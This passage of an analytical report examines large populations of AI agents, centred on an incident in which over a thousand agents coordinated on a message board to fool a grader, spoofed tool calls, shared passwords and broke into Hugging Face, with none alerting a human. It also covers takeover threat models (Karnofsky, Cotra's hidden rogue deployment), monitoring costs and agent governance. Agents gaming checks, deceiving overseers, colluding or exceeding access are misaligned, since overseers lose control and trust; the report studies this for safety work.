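Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make failures more likely. One is difficulty making believable commitments, which the board's agents faced when they could not tell who had posted an order. Another is "emergent agency", in which a group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack. The investigators believe the board's agents together reached several milestones that even a long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, partly because a lone agent cannot sacrifice itself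 and then learn from the result.

Their argument about agents that work for different people best supports the polity model. Even if every agent serves its own user faithfully, the agents will come into conflict when their users' interests diverge. Such conflicts could arise in Cursor's shared projects, where each person has a coordinator, but not in OpenAI's test, because all the agents had the same operator.

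In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents rather than in one model. In their example, agents that can each handle only one step of a financial analysis complete it together. A large enough network of such specialists might become generally intelligent without anyone intending it or noticing.

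Keeping such a network safe would then be closer to governing than to correcting one model's values. Tomašev and colleagues propose a controlled market in which every agent has an unforgeable identity that can be traced to a legal owner. Agents would build reputations and, before risky work, pay a deposit that they would lose if an overseer found them negligent or malicious. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop activity that looked dangerous. They also suggest charging agents that clutter a shared database with redundant material, since this makes the database worse for everyone.

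The agents on the board invented rough versions of some of these rules. Signatures gave them lasting identities, HOLD worked as a voluntary circuit breaker, and mailboxes reduced the clutter. But no key could be traced to a person, nobody paid a deposit, and the rules were meant to help the agents cheat. Order among agents is therefore no sign that they are safe, and better rules of this kind would have made the attack more effective.

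Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful model, because people can regulate messages and transactions more easily than thoughts. The incident gives this some support, since the board left a record that investigators could read. But such a record helps only if someone examines it. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 security incident did not realise what such boards meant.

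*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes designed agent economies from spontaneous ones, and those sealed off from the outside world from those open to it. In this incident, OpenAI had tried to build tens of thousands of sealed environments and ended up with one spontaneous, open society. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that a group can misbehave even if each member passes its own safety checks, and proposes separating powers among agents. That is true, but such misbehaviour doesn't require a polity. Shen and colleagues' consultancies behaved less ethically than single agents while everyone in them was just doing an assigned job. The board's members also weren't well behaved to begin with, as many had started looking for ways to cheat before they met.

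### Were they just copies with one aim?

A sceptic could say the board was never a society. Nearly all its members were copies of one model, many had the same problem, and they all wanted the same solution. Tomašev and colleagues accept that agents built on one base model should have fewer conflicts. Their patchwork also depends on agents with different skills, but the agents on the board differed mainly in their budgets, their tasks and what they had read.

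How the agents communicated supports the sceptic's view. The founder's first message was a string of abbreviations that a stranger could hardly have understood, yet other agents seemed to understand such posts at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents had a shared context because they were instances of the same or similar models and had similar tasks. New arrivals often joined a line of work without asking how it would help them. Of 533 agents active on the board in the hours before and during the attack, over 90% took part, though some only briefly.

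But copies with the same kind of aim can still have different goals. If each copy's goal is to pass its own task, one can succeed while another fails. The agents on the board became allies because a single trick might have worked for all of them. Only some of them adopted the group's success as a goal. OpenAI describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued whatever might be useful to the "swarm".

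The sceptic also has trouble explaining why copies disagreed about the attack. Most agents that had ethical doubts carried on, but a few withdrew, and one vetoed another's proposal. Agents with the same weights reached different conclusions because their context windows held different text. If one agent could have predicted what the others would do, the group would not have needed recruiters, countdowns or signatures.

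Developers could learn more by repeating the situation, under much better containment, with agents whose interests clash. They could score the agents against one another, so that one agent's pass lowered another's chances. If copies kept sharing everything and volunteering for risky experiments, that would be good evidence for the strong single-agent model. If they began to hide discoveries and forge messages, the customs of July would look more like those of an alliance that lasted because it suited its members.

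### The six tests on the message board

The polity model fits best on authority. The coordinators led because other agents accepted their assignments. No operator had put them in charge, and the agents did not all make the same decisions without them. Some agents also treated the board as the proper authority for misconduct. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did. At least one agent that saw a leaked key asked the board to contain the problem.

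Disputes fit the polity model fairly well too. Agents appealed to ownership, precedent and the right of veto, and a superior seldom made the final decision. But many disputes were never really settled. The polity had laws but no one to enforce them, so an agent that ignored a hold usually got its way.

Goals are harder to classify. OpenAI told each agent to complete one task by an approved method, and the agents decided on their own to try to fool the grader. Both the polity model and the strong single-agent model allow for goals that nobody assigned. Agents with the same task formed their own teams, and the founder chose an exact duplicate as its heir. This hints at loyalty to a subgroup, although agents with the same task also had the most useful notes to give one another.

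The single-agent model describes the agents' interests and information better than the polity model does. Agents rarely competed and almost never withheld what they knew. However, they had to send tens of thousands of messages to share it, and the few that withheld information did so to protect a task or a method, the sort of separate interests members of a polity would have.

The failures were far from independent. The agents had read a published paper that described a strict grader, and they repeated its description to one another until they based nearly everything they did on it. Vaid's experiments showed that agents readily copy a teammate's cheating, and this mistaken belief seems to have spread in much the same way. Shared weights need not be the cause, because the inference was reasonable and a mixed group of models might have made it too. But none of the roughly 1,200 agents persuaded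 the others to doubt it, and most already had an answer that OpenAI's actual grader would have accepted.

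## What do today's systems suggest about millions of instances?

About 1,200 agents used the message board in July. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that a population of AIs some 250,000 times larger than that could defeat humanity by sheer numbers. Other writers had worried about "superintelligence", AI so much cleverer than people that it could outwit them all. Karnofsky thinks AI about as capable as a skilled person working from a computer would be enough, because there would be so many copies of it.

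### Hundreds of millions of copies

Training a model takes a huge amount of computation once, while running a copy takes comparatively little. Karnofsky borrowed estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. On these figures, training a human-level model takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation that trained the model could therefore run copies of it for

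10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each, which Karnofsky says is roughly 5% to 10% of the size of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same machines, so there might soon be billions.

The number of copies that can run at once depends on how fast the machines are. Machines that finished the training in four months could run about 900 million copies at a time, or about 90 million if each copy needed ten times as much computation.

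Karnofsky assumes that AIs coordinate against people and sets aside why they would. People could try to switch off the servers, but a large population of AIs might recruit human allies to rent property for it, or keep its owners believing that it was still working for them. Rival companies' AIs would not keep one another in check if they were all willing to cooperate against humans.

The post's conclusion depends on the AIs being able to coordinate, but the method appears only in a footnote, which suggests that they could open email accounts and write to one another. A few hundred million copies that could not work together would pose many small problems, which people are used to dealing with.

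### How many could run today?

The essay *Counting AGIs* estimates the size of an AI population by dividing the available computing power by what one human-level AI needs. Neither number is well known, and writers disagree about what to count as one AI.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates 6.8 million "AI workers" worldwide in early 2026. Each writes 100 tokens a second for 160 hours a month, a monthly total of 57.6 million. If those hours were spread evenly around the clock, only about 1.5 million workers would be running at any moment. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives a speculative estimate in the millions for OpenAI alone, but counts only tasks that AI could already do.

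Forecasts for the near future are similar or somewhat higher. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, given the computing clusters expected by about 2027. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

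A million copies running at 50 times human speed can do as much thinking as 50 million running at human speed, with far fewer members to coordinate. A developer that could choose would probably prefer the smaller, faster population.

No single company could easily run copies of one model on all the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, most of the computing power probably lies outside the leading developers. Customers also compete for the available computing power, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Still, the hardware for a million instances exists or soon will, though it is much less certain that they could do anything together.

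### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest documented group of agents that a company has deliberately run had about 10,000 members. In September 2026, it solved a Millennium Prize Problem, which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Under these equations, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a perfectly smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

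OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided agents running an unreleased model into groups of various sizes. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, but they could message only members of their own group. They had the proof about 88 hours after the first agent started, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs.

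| Measure | Total for Navier–Stokes | Average per agent |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Messages | 2.7 million | 270 |
| Output tokens | 130 billion | 13 million |
| Tokens written per message sent | 48,000 | 48,000 |

The averages assume that exactly 10,000 agents did all the work. They are too high if the totals include other groups that tried the same problem, or if new agents replaced some of the old ones.

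On these figures, an agent that ran for the whole 88 hours sent a message about every 20 minutes and spent most of its effort on its own work. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so even if every message had been between a different pair, 95% of the pairs would never have been in direct contact. An agent also could not have read every message, because even at 50 tokens each they would total 135 million tokens, enough to fill Claude Research's 200,000-token window 675 times. The agents must have had some way to choose what to read, but OpenAI does not describe it or say whether any of them acted as orchestrators.

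### What people still decided

OpenAI's researchers chose the problems, beginning with all the open Millennium problems and a few others after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of them. For Navier–Stokes, they told some groups to look for a proof that the flow always stays smooth and others to look for a counterexample. They also set easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a frictionless fluid.

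Nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. They gave these agents the Euler result and switched them to a better-trained version of the model when it became available. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect each group's best insights and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received this kind of help.

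People made roughly the decisions a research director would make, and the agents did the research. People also set the goal and the budget, and carried information between groups that could not communicate. One good decision about where to put 10,000 agents may have mattered more than any one agent's work. The effort is therefore weak evidence that a population this large can direct itself.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits the strategy to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. It combines an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down, but they had not managed to do this with a smooth force. The rumour that prompted OpenAI concerned work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had used the same strategy on related problems with help from several AI models. Buckmaster's statement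 seems to suggest that OpenAI may have benefited from that work, but OpenAI denies having seen it.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost of the computation at several million dollars. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens agents wrote on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, or $650 per agent.

The Euler result took about 5,000 agent-hours and the Navier–Stokes result took up to 880,000, or up to 176 times as many. We can't infer a scaling law from these two results, because the second problem was harder and its agents could build on the first solution. Nobody has reported how far 100 agents would have got on Navier–Stokes in a year, which is about the same number of agent-hours. Working in parallel can save a lot of time, since a single agent would need about a century to work 880,000 hours.

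### The arithmetic of a million subagents

Suppose a company wants to organise a million subagents as a tree, with one orchestrator at the top and the subagents that do the work at the bottom. With a fan-out of f and L levels below the top, the tree has room for f to the power L workers. As illustrative figures, suppose also that each instruction keeps the meaning of the one above it with probability 0.95 and that every report is 2,000 tokens long.

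| | Fan-out of 10 | Fan-out of 100 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Levels below the top | 6 | 3 |
| Orchestrators needed | 111,111 | 10,101 |
| Workers whose instructions keep the original intent | 74% | 86% |
| Tokens of reports that each orchestrator reads | 20,000 | 200,000 |

The deep tree loses more of the intent because an instruction has only a 74% chance of passing through six levels intact (0.95 to the sixth power). About 260,000 agents would be working on something that nobody at the top asked for. These agents would be clustered, because if the top orchestrator misdescribes one of its ten tasks, all 100,000 workers below that instruction go wrong together. Reports can also lose meaning on the way up. At the same rate of loss, a message that goes down six levels and back up arrives intact only 54% of the time.

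The shallow tree has fewer handoffs, but a hundred reports fill a 200,000-token context window and leave no room for the instructions. If each worker wrote 13 million tokens, as the Navier–Stokes agents did on average, the population would write 13 trillion, and the top orchestrator would read only one token for every 65 million written. The run would cost $650 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price.

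The depth and width of the shallow tree already exist, though in different products. Claude Code allows three layers of subagents, and Moonshot says its Kimi K2.5 can direct a hundred subagents.

Real systems can avoid much of this loss. Handoffs distort the intent only if each agent learns the goal from the one above it. If every agent can also read the original request, as every new agent in Cursor's system reads the index of the Field Guide, the goal passes through one step instead of six. Workers can also ask questions, and a planner that sees a strange result can correct the instruction that caused it. An orchestrator can read the reports it receives in batches and keep notes, or have ordinary software combine them, since a program can sort a million test results without reading any of them as text.

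Some tasks need hardly any reports. In a search for a proof, thousands of agents can fail without anyone reading about it, as long as the one that succeeds can show that its proof is correct. Building a browser requires more reporting, because most of the parts have to work and fit together.

### A million checkers that count as ten

More agents can also check the work, but only if they make different mistakes. Let r be the correlation between two checkers' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together. If r is the same for every pair, the average verdict of n checkers is as reliable as that of

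n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r = 0.1, ten checkers are worth about five, and a hundred are worth nine. As n grows, the value approaches 1/r, so a million are worth barely ten. With r = 0.3, no number of checkers would be worth more than about three.

The formula applies to averages, such as the mean of many scores, but not exactly to the chance that every reviewer misses the same bug. No one has measured r for a large deployed group, but the studies of models that choose the same wrong answers suggest that it is well above zero, even between competitors' models. It could also rise while a group works if members copy one another's verdicts, as agents copied an accepted cheat in Vaid's experiments.

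Adding a different kind of check helps more than adding reviewers of the same kind. Lean checks every step of a proof mechanically, so the Navier–Stokes agents did not have to vote on whether theirs was right. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant, but a few experts can do that. Business plans and designs have no such test, so a million reviewers from one model family may be little better than a dozen.

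### Who can read a million transcripts?

Outsiders who want to know what a large group of agents did have a harder job than an orchestrator, which has its own agents' cooperation. The best example is the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 in API credits (payment for using the model) in six days, or roughly $300 for each of some 1,300 transcripts. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

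The GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did most of the reading often managed large nested trees of subagents. The agents reconstructed events, looked for patterns and picked out a few passages for the investigators to read. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often failed to highlight what mattered most. The investigators tried to spot-check it but had to trust much of it without checking, and they missed some of the agents' errors for a while. The investigators think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of those errors. However, no team of people could have read the material in the time available.

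So the investigators were at the top of a tree, with the same problem as the orchestrator that reads one token in 65 million. They also could not rule out that their agents had lied, or that reading about collusion had encouraged Sol to collude.

The transcripts were not a perfect record either. At least 96 of them, or about 7%, contained "spoofed" tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST" instead. The agents wanted to fool the grader they imagined was reading their work. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they might have missed more careful ones.

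At the same price per transcript, reviewing the Navier–Stokes group would cost about $3 million, nearly half the list price of the group's work. Reviewing a million transcripts would cost $300 million. A company could pay that, but at the same rate the analysis would run to hundreds of thousands of pages, too many for people to check.

Reading a random sample of transcripts takes much less work than reading them all. A thousand are enough to estimate how common a habit is to within about three percentage points, whether the population has ten thousand members or a million. Sampling works badly for rare behaviour. If ten agents in a million were copying the model's weights to an outside server, a sample of a thousand would have a 1% chance of including even one of them. A sample also omits most of the links between agents. Wijk and colleagues understood the attack largely by tracing messages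 to the agents that wrote and read them, which required transcripts from nearly the whole group.

Automatic monitors that watch every agent as it works could catch some problems that sampling misses. OpenAI says it applied monitoring and isolation throughout the Navier–Stokes effort. But such monitors are models too, so a million of them may all miss the same problems.

### Do coordination costs set a limit?

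One way to read this record is that agents in large populations will hinder one another. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns a team needs grows faster than the team. Their formula comes from small teams and may not hold for large ones, but if it did, 10,000 agents would need about 2,100 turns each. An agent with 13 million tokens to spend would then have about 6,000 per turn, which is plenty. A million agents would need 60,000 turns each, and the same budget would leave each agent about 220 tokens per turn. That is close to the 170 with which Kim and colleagues' orchestrated teams struggled.

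On this reading, 10,000 agents were feasible because each had a huge budget, and a million would need either far larger budgets or far less contact with one another. A population that rarely communicates can still search for proofs or earn money on unrelated jobs, but it would be much less able to carry out a plan with many parts that depend on one another.

The other reading is that particular designs cause these problems, and better designs keep removing them. Cursor's redesign cut merge conflicts from tens of thousands to under a thousand without changing the model. Human organisations have also improved how they coordinate over centuries. The US armed forces have roughly two million active and reserve members, each of whom reads at most a tiny part of what the others write.

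Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, worries that AI systems are better at coordinating than humans and much faster, citing the agents' cooperation and self-sacrifice in the Hugging Face attack. The message board supports the claim about speed, since few human strangers could divide up a project within hours. It supports the claim about skill less well, because agents sometimes overwrote one another's files or ignored requests to wait, and many put their effort into fooling a check that OpenAI did not use.

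The right experiment could easily distinguish the two readings. OpenAI could give the same hard problem and the same total number of tokens to groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, then repeat the test after each improvement in how the agents are organised. If the best-performing group size kept rising, that would suggest the difficulty of coordination is an engineering problem, whereas levelling off would suggest a limit. The existing evidence suggests that the answer depends on the task, since groups have grown largest where the work splits into separate pieces or where a machine can check the result.

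Karnofsky's scenario includes work that divides easily among copies, such as looking for security holes and trading on markets. It also includes preparing an uprising in secret, which doesn't divide easily because any member can give it away. If each of a million agents had an independent one-in-a-million chance of revealing the plan, it would have only a 37% chance of staying secret, compared with 99% for 10,000 agents. Shared weights would help the conspirators here, since copies that all decide alike may all keep quiet, as the agents on the message board did when none of them alerted a human.

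The conspiracy might not need a million members. *Counting AGIs* notes that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers have driven recent progress in AI. If agents became as good as those researchers, a group the size of the Navier–Stokes one could speed up that progress considerably, without anyone first having to work out how to organise millions.

### Cotra's warning and two sceptical replies

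The Hugging Face attack was much larger than Cotra expected when the investigation began. Cotra had expected a few agents that had escaped separately, or one agent with several subagents. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on August 28, Cotra (2026) compares what the team found with the cheating that developers knew of six months earlier, and writes that the incident seems to have covered over half the distance to a complete takeover by AI. This describes how far agents' behaviour has moved, and does not mean that a takeover has a 50% chance of happening.

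Readers asked what the remaining half would consist of, and two days later Cotra added an explanation to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Cotra writes that earlier cheats typically involved single agents that edited a test or opened an answer file, but this time more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that continued after many of them had stopped running. Another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness might lead agents to maintain a rogue deployment, a hidden group running on the AI company's own computers. Cotra thinks leading agents will probably be able to do this within six months.

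From there, the group could weaken the systems meant to detect it and recruit each new model the company trained. As the company handed over more of its work, the group might gain control over how future AI was built, and governments and armies might by then depend on that AI. In this account, unlike in Karnofsky's, the agents would not have to rent servers through human allies, because the population grows as the company keeps supplying computers and better models.

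The second step is probably the weakest. The agents in July were trying to get a passing grade on a task that would soon end, whereas members of a hidden group would have to stay loyal to it even as new models arrived with different training. The board's customs did pass from one set of agents to the next, but only over days and between instances of much the same models.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) see the same incident mainly as a security failure. They argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it and that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions. They also think it supports their view that danger from AI will grow gradually enough for people to respond, because the agents' behaviour became public and drew a fierce reaction while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and incompetent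 at hiding their traces.

They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and say that control will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest in it. They disagree with the safety community about priorities, and would work on control and specific dangers such as cyberattacks before trying to give AI better values.

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport raises a different objection. He thinks a model that explains its actions is probably rationalising them afterwards with familiar tropes from its training text. If so, selected excerpts are poor evidence of a unified will with malicious intent. This is a fair warning about the more dramatic quotations, but it weakens the rest of the evidence less, because agents did break into Hugging Face and pass one another tools and passwords, regardless of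 their reasoning.

Cotra and the two sceptics who stress security, Kapoor and Narayanan, disagree most about whether the next incident will be as easy to see. Cotra points out that the agents were barely trying to hide from people, and that the methods they developed to fool a grader would alter the same logs that people read. The investigators discovered this only on their second-to-last day. Kapoor and Narayanan can reply that the investigators did discover it, and that the agents' attempts were crude.

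Better security would have kept the July agents from communicating, which nobody had meant them to do. Isolating the agents would not work for a group like the one that solved Navier–Stokes, because its members had to exchange messages to do their work. Whoever monitors such a group has to tell useful cooperation from unwanted cooperation across 2.7 million messages.
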